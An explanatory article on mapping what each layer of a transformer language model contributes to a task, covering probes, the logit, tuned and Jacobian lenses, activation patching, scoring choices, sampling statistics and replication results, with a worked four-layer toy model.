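# Mapping what each transformer layer contributes to a task

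## What a layer map is and what it measures

A layer map describes what each layer, or range of layers, in a transformer language model contributes to one task, and includes the measurements that support the description. The transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models, and its layers are similar processing steps that run in a fixed order. A map for two-digit addition might show that layers 12 to 15 of some model copy the two numbers to the place where the answer will appear, that layers 18 to 24 compute the sum, and that the last few layers put the sum into the requested format. (The layer numbers are invented.) Each map applies to one model on one kind of prompt. Broader accounts that divide a model's layers into a few stages regardless of the task are based on many such maps.

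Layer mapping is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, treats it as diagnosis, in which researchers first locate the components responsible for a behaviour and then intervene on them. Layer mapping is occasionally called "computational stratigraphy", after the study of rock layers, though the analogy is loose because a later transformer layer can erase what an earlier one added.

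### The parts of a transformer

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, called the token's embedding. From then on, each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer computes an output from these vectors and adds it back to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out this view of transformers, and much of the later literature uses its vocabulary. A layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix to get its input, and "writes" to the stream when it adds its output.

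A layer has two parts, or sublayers. The attention sublayer computes, for each position, a weighted mixture of information from that position and the ones before it, and it is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. The MLP sublayer (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward block) works on each position separately and passes the vector through a non-linear function. The whole layer then comes to one line:

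h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the residual stream entering layer l, a(l) is the output of the attention sublayer and m(l) is the output of the MLP. Layers are counted from 1, so h(1) is the embedding and h(L+1) is the output of the last of L layers. Many papers count from 0, so layer numbers from different papers can be off by one. The sublayers run in sequence, so the MLP's input is h(l) + a(l), as *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) describes for the Llama and Qwen models it studies. Each sublayer rescales a copy of its input, but its output is added to the unscaled stream. Subtracting h(l) from h(l+1) therefore gives layer l's contribution.

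Most of the methods rely on two properties of this equation. First, a layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative, so information can remain there unchanged for many layers. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer) and some MLP neurons remove information this way. Second, the final vector is the sum of the embedding and every sublayer's output.

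At the end the model applies one more normalisation and then the unembedding, the matrix that turns the last residual vector into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. Many recent models use a normalisation called RMSNorm, which divides the vector by σ, the root mean square of its entries, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. If one holds σ at the value it had in the actual run, the logit of a token w splits into a sum:

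logit(w) = (1/σ) × [h(1) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L) + m(L)] · u(w)

where u(w) is the unembedding vector of w with the gains folded in. Every sublayer has its own term. The split is exact for that run, though σ itself depends on all the layers, so the terms do not quite predict what would happen if one of them went missing. A single logit also has no absolute scale, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, note, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers often use the logit difference instead: the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one.

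The update equation does not hold for some new models. Manifold-constrained hyper-connections, a design from *mHC* (2025), replace the single stream with several parallel ones. Each layer takes a weighted mixture of the streams as input and spreads its output back over them, while another learned matrix mixes the streams with each other. The change in the streams across a layer is therefore no longer just the layer's output. The *Motif 3* (2026) technical report describes a model with four such streams. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter model of this type to study it, and they warn that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly. Researchers usually draw layer maps for single-stream models.

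### Four questions about a layer

"What does this layer do?" sounds like one question. It runs together at least four, and each has its own type of measurement.

| Question | Measurement | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Is the information present? | Linear probe: a linear classifier or regression that learns to predict a property from one layer's activations (the numbers the layer produces on a given input) | Accuracy on examples outside the probe's training set |
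| Is it already in output form? | Logit lens: the model's own final normalisation and unembedding, applied to an intermediate residual vector | A provisional logit for every token |
| Does the output depend on this layer? | Ablation, which removes a layer's output or puts an uninformative value in its place, or activation patching, which swaps in the value from another prompt | The change in the final score |
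| How much did this layer add directly? | Direct logit attribution: the projection of one layer's output onto the answer direction of the unembedding | The layer's own term in the final logit |

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides interpretability methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene on it. Ablation and patching are interventions, while probes, the logit lens and direct logit attribution observe a run without changing it.

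Presence is the easiest of the four to establish and the easiest to over-interpret. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) measured how many layers can separate presence from dependence in Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer model. They generated 28 research-planning dialogues between characters at four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor, none of whom stated a credential. Probes then predicted the partner's level from the residual stream at the position just before the model's next turn. Accuracy peaked at 0.79 at layer 8, against 0.25 for guessing, and fell to near chance by layer 40. They then took pairs of dialogues that differed only in one participant's expertise, added the difference between the two activations at a single layer, and measured how much of it reached a fixed readout at the last layer. The result was 0.01 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36,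 where 1 means all of it.

Some of that rise is built into the method, because a late patch has fewer layers to pass through before the readout, and a patch at the readout layer itself scores about 1 by construction. Still, layer 36 is more than forty layers from the end. The readout measures a probe's confidence, not the model's answer, so the next-token predictions are a better check. Late patches changed about a third of the five most probable tokens, while patches at layer 8 changed almost none. The experiment used one model and a small synthetic corpus, and Okamoto and Sarti present it as an initial demonstration.

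The same gap is starker in much smaller models. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies models that learn to handle nested brackets. At a closing bracket, probes can recover how deep the nesting is, how far back the matching opener lies, and which opener is on top of the stack (still waiting for its partner). Removing the directions that encode depth and distance has almost no effect on performance, whereas blocking attention to the matching opener makes performance collapse. These are different kinds of intervention, so their effects are not perfectly comparable, but the near-zero effect of removing depth and distance would be hard to explain if the model needed either.

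A layer can also affect the answer when a probe finds little there. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, probes recover little about the count from the object tokens, yet patching those tokens flips the model's answer. In the final layer, probes recover the count well from object tokens, but patching them no longer affects the answer. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a layer is irrelevant, since the layer may hold information that contributes to the answer but does not yet correspond to the label the probe is trained to predict.

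An answer can be present at a layer without being in output form. The logit lens detects only what lies along the directions that the unembedding uses, so a probe can find an answer that the lens misses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the lens gives an aggregate view of the stream, whereas direct logit attribution isolates the output of one layer. If the right answer first ranks top in the lens after layer 20, that layer may have added only the last small piece of it.

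### Direct and total effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses definitions from causal inference to show why dependence on a layer and the layer's direct contribution need not agree. Both are measured by replacing the layer's output in a finished run with something else, such as zeros. The total effect is the change in the score when every later layer recomputes its output from the altered stream. The direct effect is the change in the score when every other layer's output is held at its value from the original run, so that only the layer's own vector going into the unembedding changes. With σ fixed and zeros as the replacement, the direct effect is the layer's term in the logit sum, apart from the sign, so direct logit attribution can measure it without a second run. With σ fixed, the total effect is the direct effect plus whatever the later layers changed in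 response.

A layer's output at an earlier token has no direct effect on the prediction at the last token, because it can only reach that prediction through attention in a later layer. Early layers tend to have large total effects but almost no direct effect, because their output is used by later layers.

McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, since removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. They measured both effects for every sublayer of a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, on prompts that ask for facts. For most prompts and layers the direct effect was larger, and outside the late layers the two measures barely correlated. They attribute this to self-repair, in which later layers make up for part of the damage when an earlier one is removed. So a layer with a small total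 effect may still have contributed in the intact run, and the model may still need a layer whose direct effect is small. They also concede that whole layers are probably too coarse to capture everything of interest, which is a limitation of layer maps in general.

### A four-layer example

We can check each method's results against a model whose workings we already know. The following model has four layers and is small enough to compute by hand.

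The correct answer to a prompt is a sign, s, which is either +1 or −1. The prompt also uses one of two templates, marked by t, which is also +1 or −1 and doesn't affect the correct answer. The residual vector at the final position has three coordinates, x1, x2 and x3, which all start at zero. The model has no normalisation, and the output is read only from x1. The vocabulary has two tokens, "+1" with logit x1/2 and "−1" with logit −x1/2. The score is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, which equals s times x1.

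Layer 1 does what an attention sublayer does in a real model: it reads s from the context and adds 2s to x2. Layer 2 adds t to x3, which no later layer reads. Layer 3 adds 1.5 times x2 to x1. Layer 4 adds x2 minus x1/3 to x1. For a prompt with s = +1 and t = +1 the run goes like this:

| After | Added by the layer | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1 | 2s = 2, to x2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
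| Layer 2 | t = 1, to x3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Layer 3 | 1.5 × 2 = 3, to x1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Layer 4 | 2 − 3/3 = 1, to x1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The final x1 and the score are both 4. With s = −1, x1 and x2 change sign, so x1 ends at −4, but the score is still 4. Changing t changes only x3.

After layer 1, the answer is present in x2, but the output depends only on x1. Layer 1 adds nothing to x1 itself, yet the score would be zero without it. Layer 2 writes a variable that can be read off the stream but that the answer never needs, like nesting depth in the bracket model. Layer 4's second term subtracts a third of the value x1 holds on reaching that layer, so layer 4 adds more when layer 3 has written less, which matters when layer 3 is removed.

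## Choosing the task, the prompts and the score

In the four-layer example, the answer was one token, every prompt had the same form, and there was only one position to measure. With a real model, researchers have to decide what counts as the task, which prompts represent it, where in the prompt to measure, how finely to divide the model, and how to score the output. Each choice can change which layers appear to matter most.

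### Narrowing the task

"Arithmetic" is too broad a task to map, but predicting the sum or difference of two numbers of at most two digits is narrow enough. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines its arithmetic task this way (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). The answer should be checkable and fall at a known token, because the logit lens, direct logit attribution and most patching experiments take their score from the logits at a single position.

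Some tokenizers keep 391 as a single token and others split it into digits, which is why Mueller and colleagues left Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 out of the arithmetic part of one of their comparisons. Scoring only one digit can change the task. For 23 × 17 = 391, a model can get the first digit from a rough estimate of size and the last digit from 3 × 7 alone. When several tokens are acceptable answers, researchers can add up their probabilities, as *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) does for continuations that fit the literal or the figurative reading of an idiom.

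The model also has to be able to do the task. In the benchmark's tests, Llama-3.1 8B answered 96% of the additions correctly, while GPT-2 small got none right, so there would be nothing to explain in a map of addition in GPT-2 small.

### Building contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two prompts that differ in one fact and therefore have different answers. Activation patching from one prompt to the other shows which layers handle that difference, but not which layers handle what the prompts share.

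Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" traces information about the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian version traces information about the language. A pair of prompts asking for Angela Merkel's country and Joe Biden's country can reveal layers that distinguish the two people, but not layers that work out that the answer is a country, since that step is the same for both prompts.

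Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how this choice affects results on indirect object identification, a task with prompts like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found three attention heads in GPT-2 small, called name movers, that copy the right name to the output. Patching detected at most one of the three when Zhang and Nanda altered only the second "John", but almost every variant of the method found all three when they altered the first "John" and "Mary" instead. Altering the second "John" changes which name is the answer but leaves both names in the prompt, so patching mostly traces the earlier step of choosing between them.

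The two prompts should have the same number of tokens. Patching copies the vector at position 7 of one run, for example, into position 7 of the other, and one extra token would shift everything after it. If the prompts contain numbers, it also helps to keep the digit count the same. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, studied six models and found extra distance between the representations of numbers on either side of a digit-count boundary, such as 99 and 100. A pair that crosses such a boundary therefore changes the digit count as well as the number's value. Researchers sometimes add random noise to the embeddings when no replacement of the right length exists. Zhang and Nanda advise against noise where a replacement is possible, because it gives the model inputs unlike its training data.

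### Positions and level of detail

Every layer runs at every token position and can do different work at each. In "23 × 17 =", a middle layer might combine the digits of 17 at the token for 17 and bring in information from both operands at the last position. Averaging over positions would mix these two contributions together. It is sensible to measure at least at the tokens that carry the facts, at the operator or relation word, and at the last position.

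It's safer to define positions by their role than by their number, because the second operand may be the third token in one template and the ninth in another. The method used to extract a vector also affects which layers seem to hold information about a word's meaning, according to *Where meaning lives* (2026), which compares ten models.

Researchers also choose how finely to divide the model. A model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer has 64 sublayers and 1,024 heads, so measuring every head at five positions takes 5,120 measurements for each prompt pair. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream, layer by layer, and refining from there. Patching the stream replaces everything that the earlier layers have accumulated, so it shows where the relevant information is rather than which layer produced it. To find which layer produced it, researchers have to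 patch each layer's own output. Measuring only whole layers can also hide opposing effects within them. If the attention sublayer adds 2 to the logit difference and the MLP subtracts 2, the layer's direct contribution is zero.

Finer maps are harder to reproduce, and two of them can differ even when the underlying mechanism is the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits (sets of components and connections that account for a behaviour) from five small models on a simple copying task. When they repeated the extraction on the same kind of text, they got circuits with different connections that computed the same thing.

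Some researchers instead patch several neighbouring layers together. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that patching windows of three, five and ten layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as those from summing the single-layer effects. Such a peak shows the effect of the whole window, and Zhang and Nanda suggest trying single layers first.

### Comparing scores

Suppose a model chooses between only two tokens, and removing a certain layer lowers the logit difference by 3 on each of two prompts. With the layer in place, the model gives its preferred token a probability close to 1 on the first prompt and much closer to one half on the second.

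| Score | Confident prompt: before → after | Uncertain prompt: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 8 → 5 | 1 → −2 |
| Probability of the right answer | 99.97% → 99.33% | 73.1% → 11.9% |
| Log-probability | −0.0003 → −0.0067 | −0.31 → −2.13 |
| Top answer correct? | yes → yes | yes → no |

The logit difference falls by the same amount on both prompts. Probability falls by 0.6 percentage points on the first, which makes the layer look nearly irrelevant, and by 61 points on the second, which makes it look decisive. Log-probability also barely changes when the model is confident, though it is closer to linear in the logit difference when the right answer is unlikely. Accuracy changes only on the second prompt.

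These distortions appear in real experiments. GPT-2 small has two heads that push against the right name in the indirect-object task. After Zhang and Nanda altered the prompt, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so patching in a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, just short of their detection threshold, so they missed that head. They detected both heads when they used the logit difference instead. The choice of score also changed how important different positions looked when they patched MLP outputs on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. The last token of the subject had 4.33 times the effect of the subject's middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

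Both papers recommend the logit difference for finding components. It is the logarithm of the odds between two answers, so a difference of 3.5 means that the right answer is about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. The wrong answer is normally the one that fits the other prompt in the pair. A patching result is often rescaled so that prompts are comparable:

recovery = (patched − altered) / (original − altered)

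where each term is a logit difference, 0 means that the patch restored nothing, and 1 means that it restored the original score. The measure can mislead, however. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a patch that simply damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like a recovery. They suggest checking the individual logits too.

Accuracy is a poor measure of small contributions because it credits only the component that happens to change the answer. It is more useful for testing whether the components on a finished map support correct answers. Full generation, in which the model writes out its answer and the researcher grades it, is closest to ordinary use and hard to avoid when the answer spans several tokens or follows written reasoning. But each generated token becomes input for the next, so a small early change can change the rest of the text, and maps based on generation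 can differ from maps based on likelihood.

### Sample size, filtering and baselines

Researchers often keep only the pairs in which the model answers both prompts correctly, as Mueller and colleagues do in part of their benchmark, because a patch can hardly restore an answer the model never had. But this filter favours easy prompts. If a model has memorised 12 × 12 but fails on 37 × 26, the filtered map may show recall rather than multiplication. The filter can also discard most of the pairs. Gemma-2 2B gets 43% of the benchmark's subtractions right, so if errors were independent, only about 18% of pairs would remain. Reports should give the share of pairs kept, and comparisons between models should use the prompts that both models answer correctly.

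Effects also vary from prompt to prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured the exact effect of each connection between components in GPT-2 small and found that its standard deviation was often about half its mean. With that much spread, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect is about ±20% of the mean with 25 prompts and ±7% with 200. For faster methods that estimate effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

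Méloux and colleagues tested how much this affects a finished result by using the bootstrap. They drew new samples of the same size from the existing prompts, allowing repeats, and reran the whole analysis on each. Across three tasks and three models, two circuits from different bootstrap samples shared on average 56% of the connections that appeared in either. They recommend at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest 80% overlap as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Whole layers may well be more stable than single connections. For layers, the same procedure gives an interval for each layer's effect and the share of resamples in which that layer ranks first.

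Held-out prompts test whether the map depends on particular wording. Mueller and colleagues write their arithmetic questions in six templates and keep a private test set for the name task with names that appear nowhere in the public data. Prompts that share an underlying question belong on the same side of the split, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) groups its probe data this way. A head's label from one task may also not hold on ordinary text. Earlier researchers had called one head in the small model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) checked it on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases.

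A baseline shows what result a method would give if there were nothing to find. For probes, researchers can shuffle the labels or run the same analysis on a copy of the model with random weights. The section on probes describes stricter controls. For circuits, Mueller and colleagues compare against randomly selected connections. On arithmetic in Llama-3.1 8B, the random selections scored 0.75 on a measure of distance from the full model's behaviour, while the best methods scored 0.00.

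In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Bouwens used a small sample to find the depth at which each task category becomes decodable. The sample had 215 prompts in 16 categories, about 13 per category, and Bouwens trained 128 linear probes on the layers of four instruction-tuned models. Some categories, including spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became decodable earlier than others, and accuracy for Mistral-7B dropped in its late layers.

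Bouwens is right to report only early, middle and late bins rather than rank exact layers. Two models' orderings are compared by correlating the ranks of the 16 categories, so the sample size is 16, however many prompts there are. The true correlation must be about 0.65 or higher for the design to have an 80% chance of detecting it. By the standard approximation, detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 categories. The orderings also depended on preprocessing. Those from raw activations correlated at only 0.287 with those from the default method, which standardises the activations, and rescaling each sample to unit length lowered the correlation to 0.101. Bouwens makes no causal claim about any layer.

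More data doesn't help rank the layers if the task is so easy that the probe scores high at all of them. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) trained probes on 1,900 samples per model to identify which of five kinds of system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text) a model had received. Accuracy averaged 97.8% and was above 85% at every layer of 14 models, compared with 21% for guessing.

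### A specification for two-digit multiplication

If a model's tokenizer keeps numbers up to 999 in one token, a suitable task is two-digit multiplication with products below 1,000. This includes 1,490 of the 8,100 two-digit problems. Every answer is then one token, but the restriction favours small operands. It's best to write the plan down before looking at any layer.

| Decision | Specification |
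|---|---|
| Task | Predict the product of two two-digit numbers, where the product has three digits |
| Prompts | Six templates, such as "23 × 17 =" and "What is 23 times 17?"; end each so that the next token is the number itself (a space may need its own token) |
| Main contrast | Change the second operand only: 23 × 17 (391) against 23 × 19 (437) |
| Further contrasts | Change the first operand; in a separate set, change × to +, noting that the answer usually loses a digit |
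| Positions | First operand, operator, second operand, last token before the answer |
| Level of detail | Residual stream at every layer, then attention and MLP outputs; heads only in layers that stand out |
| Main score | Logit of 391 minus logit of 437, with recovery on the 0-to-1 scale |
| Also record | Both logits separately, and whether the model's written answer is correct |
| Filter | Keep pairs with both answers correct; report the share kept, and repeat the main measurement on all pairs |
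| Sample | At least 200 pairs after filtering, with each problem in one pair only; otherwise use a stronger model |
| Held-out data | Explore with four templates and test on the other two with new problems; keep 23 × 17 and 17 × 23 on the same side |
| Uncertainty | 1,000 bootstrap samples of pairs; a 95% interval for each layer |
| Baselines | For patching, score each pair with the answers of another pair; for probes, use shuffled labels and a random-weight copy |
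| Reporting | Early, middle and late thirds, unless the intervals for differences between layers support a finer ranking |

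## Reading a prediction from the middle of the network

With the prompts, positions and score settled, the cheapest measurement is the logit lens, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. For one prompt, the procedure is:

1. Run the model and save the residual vector after every layer, at the position just before the answer.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation and unembedding to each saved vector, skipping the layers in between.
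3. At each layer, record the right answer's rank among all tokens, its probability and the logit difference.
4. Record how far the layer's distribution is from the model's final one. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two are identical.

For a model with RMSNorm, the logit of token w after layer l is

lens(l, w) = (1/σ(l)) × h(l+1) · u(w)

where h(l+1) is the stream after layer l and σ(l) is the root mean square of its entries. This is the logit sum given earlier, cut off at layer l, except that the divisor comes from layer l and not from the end of the model. Every token has the same divisor, so it can't change the ranks, but it does stretch or shrink the logit differences. The rise in logit difference from one layer to the next is therefore only roughly what that layer added.

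The four-layer example has no normalisation, so the readings come straight from x1:

| After | Logit difference | Probability of the right answer | KL divergence from the final distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50% | 0.60 |
| Layer 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.60 |
| Layer 2 | 0 | 50% | 0.60 |
| Layer 3 | 3 | 95.3% | 0.01 |
| Layer 4 | 4 | 98.2% | 0 |

Nothing seems to happen until layer 3, because layer 1 writes the sign to x2, which the lens does not read.

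The method comes from a blog post, nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020), which applied it to the 48-layer version of GPT-2, using the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as input. The earliest layers often gave nonsense, later layers gave words of the right type, and still later ones gave better guesses. After "model with 175", for example, an intermediate guess was "million", though the model's final prediction was a comma (the text had "billion"). By the middle layers, the model's final prediction usually ranked high already.

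One of the post's examples didn't fit this gradual picture. The prompt used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated it up to "say", so the model only had to copy a word. It predicted "plasma", but the word became the lens's top prediction only in the very last layers. The model must have kept some record of the word until then in a form the lens does not show. nostalgebraist warned from the start that the activations probably contain other information that can't be understood as predictions over tokens.

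### Why early layers decode badly

A middle layer need not use the same coordinates as the last one. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer. The lens would then return gibberish, even though no information had been lost. In real models, each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so there is little to gain from changing coordinates, and they mostly stay the same. But the match with the last layer is only approximate, and it is worst in the early layers.

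Three kinds of mismatch matter: scale, offset and basis. The final normalisation removes differences in overall length, but a few entries in an early vector may be far larger, relative to the rest, than they are at the last layer, and they then dominate the reading. An offset occurs when the average vector at a layer differs from the average at the last layer, and it pushes the same tokens up on every prompt. Only a difference of basis reflects work that the model still has to do, as in the toy model, where a later layer moves the sign from x2 to x1.

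### The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to correct for these mismatches. It puts a learned affine map (a matrix and an added vector) in front of the logit lens, with a separate map for each layer:

tuned(l) = softmax(unembed(norm(A(l) h(l+1) + b(l))))

Training adjusts A(l) and b(l) so that the result comes as close as possible to the model's final distribution on ordinary text. The matrix A(l) can correct scale and basis, and the vector b(l) can remove an offset.

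In the toy model, the final x1 is always twice the x2 that layer 1 wrote. A well-trained tuned lens would learn this, and its readings would be 0, 4, 4, 4, 4. It now detects layer 1, but it also shows the final answer there, before layers 3 and 4 have run, because it has learned to compute their result from x2.

The tuned lens can even read an answer that the model has not looked up yet. Suppose the layer that writes the template marker t came first, and that t happened to equal s on 90% of the training prompts. The model would not yet have written anything about s to the stream, but the tuned lens would have learned to guess s from t. Its score would be about 2 when t and s match and about −2 when they don't.

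The Jacobian lens replaces training with a derivative. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define it as

J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t)

jacobian(l) = softmax(unembed(norm(J(l) h_l)))

Here h_l(t) is the stream after layer l at position t, and h_final(t′) is the stream after the last layer at position t′, where t′ is t or a later position. (The t here is a position, not the toy model's template marker.) Each entry of the matrix measures how much a small change in one coordinate at layer l changes one coordinate after the last layer. The average runs over positions and over 1,000 prompts resembling the text models are trained on. If J(l) is the identity matrix, the result is the ordinary logit lens.

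Gurnee and colleagues object that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output on prompts where the model works through an unspoken intermediate step. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned, uses the word "basketball" to explain how a trained map differs from the derivative. A trained map predicts what the last layer will contain when a middle layer represents basketball, including anything that usually goes with basketball. The derivative measures what the model would be more likely to say if the middle layer represented basketball very slightly more strongly, a change so small that it sets off little further processing.

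The toy model shows both the advantage and its limit. In the version where t is written first, the Jacobian lens gives 0 at that point because no later layer uses x3, so the derivative is zero. But in the original version it gives 4 from layer 1 onwards, just like the tuned lens, because all the later steps are linear and the derivative includes them in full. So an early reading from either lens shows that the answer can be obtained from the information present at that layer, but not that the layer computed it.

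Unlike the other two, the Jacobian lens uses an average that includes later positions, so a high-ranking word is one that the vector tends to make the model say at some point, not necessarily next. According to the review, including later positions accounts for most of the improvement that Gurnee and colleagues measured, because versions restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

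### Evidence for the Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one experiment, they told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence. At a token in the middle of the sentence, the lens's top words were "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, the next piece of the sentence replaced them. None of the arithmetic appeared in the output, so we wouldn't expect a lens that only tracked the next token to show it.

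Across many prompts, readings were noisy for roughly the first third of the model, meaningful from about 38% to 92% of its depth, and close to ordinary next-token prediction after that. The Jacobian and logit lenses agreed only in the last several layers. Gurnee and colleagues still found the logit lens useful, and preferred it to the tuned lens for studying intermediate steps.

They don't know whether the first third of the network contains nothing that could be put into words or whether the lens fails there. In a related experiment that didn't use the lens, they mixed the input embeddings of two country names in varying proportions and measured where the resulting vector lay between the two pure cases. In early layers, its position shifted smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the depth, it stayed near one country or the other and switched sharply between them. So something in the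 model changes at that depth, but this isn't evidence that earlier layers hold no readable words.

Interventions provide a stronger test than readings. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a member of a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the lens direction for its choice with the direction for another member. The substitute entered the model's five most probable answers in 88% of trials. Some effect is expected because the lens is built from effects on the output, so they also took a vector for each concept from a separate procedure and split it into a part made up of a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of the variance, yet swapping along it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder at the same strength. The lens therefore cannot show most of what a vector contains, which is a drawback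 for mapping layers.

Independent work on an open model supports the claim that the Jacobian lens finds intermediate steps early. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) built a viewer that applies both lenses to every layer and token, and used it on Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers. Their prompts had the form "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the city's token, the right state was among the Jacobian lens's top five words from layer 7 (the median over 25 prompts), but it was among the logit lens's top five only from layer 22. A wrong state, taken from another prompt, never entered the top five of either lens. Layer 7 is about a fifth of the way through the network, so early layers can sometimes be read.

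The Jacobian lens had a much smaller advantage over the logit lens for final answers. Zahedi and colleagues gave the same model 400 questions to solve step by step and looked for the answer before the model had written any reasoning. Among the simple retrieval questions it got right, the answer was the top word somewhere in the network for 92% with the Jacobian lens and 89% with the logit lens. The rates were 43% and 39% for questions needing two facts, and 5% and 7% for ordering puzzles, which was no higher than for a wrong answer. Where both lenses found the answer, the Jacobian lens found it at most two layers earlier. The experiment included no edits, so the results don't show whether the model used these early answers.

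Their edits to the capital questions show why that matters. "Texas" was readable at the Dallas token and later at the last token of the prompt. Swapping the state's direction for another state's at the city token produced the new state's capital in 92% of cases, but the same swap at the last token did so in at most 8%. A table of lens readings would not reveal this difference, because it would show the same word in both places.

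The logit lens and Jacobian directions for a word had different effects. For making the last token output a chosen word, adding the logit lens's direction worked from layers 6–8, while adding the Jacobian direction worked only from layers 22–30. The Jacobian direction was far better for changing a fact that later tokens would use. The two directions for the same word were almost unrelated at layer 8 (a cosine similarity of 0.06, where 1 means identical) and similar only near the top (0.79 at layer 33). This fits their definitions, since the logit lens's direction represents the word as the final layer reads it, and the Jacobian direction represents whatever the remaining layers tend to turn into that word.

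The reviewer, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried to reproduce the original findings by fitting a Jacobian lens to Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 prompts. They reproduced the results on multilingual text and misspelled words, and found a weak effect when they swapped the thing the model was about to name. Their poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

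The results on two-step factual questions also differed between Claude and Qwen. In Claude's middle layers, replacing the intermediate step (France) changed the answer more than replacing the answer (Paris) did. This is good evidence that the intermediate step is real, because replacing the answer should work about as well if the two words merely had similar directions. In Qwen, replacing the answer always worked better. The reviewer suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, and remains convinced that the lens finds real intermediate variables. But the evidence for using the lens to map arithmetic in an open model is weaker than the Claude results suggest.

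### The GPT-2 replication

A separate test on GPT-2 small and medium found that the Jacobian lens did worse than the plain logit lens. The main measure was the rank each lens gave the model's own next token on 60 new prompts. In GPT-2 small, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers compared. Its median rank stayed between 1 and 43, while the Jacobian lens's was in the thousands in the early layers. In GPT-2 medium, the test counted the Jacobian lens as better at one of 23 layers, but the reported ranks there were 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens, effectively a tie.

 

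This measure does not quite fit the lens's purpose. Gurnee and colleagues also report that the lens's top words almost never match the next token in early layers, and they don't regard that as a fault. But the Jacobian lens also did worse on the second measure in the GPT-2 test, which was predicting tokens one to five places further on. In the medium model the gap grew with distance, the opposite of what one would expect from a lens designed to pick up later words.

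A coding error is an unlikely explanation, because the code reproduced the logit lens exactly when J was set to the identity, and its derivatives matched a direct numerical check. The small fitting sample is a more obvious weakness, since the first lens used 30 sequences and the original work used 1,000 prompts. But refitting on 150 sequences changed little, and according to the review, 10 prompts worked almost as well as 1,000 in Gurnee and colleagues' tests.

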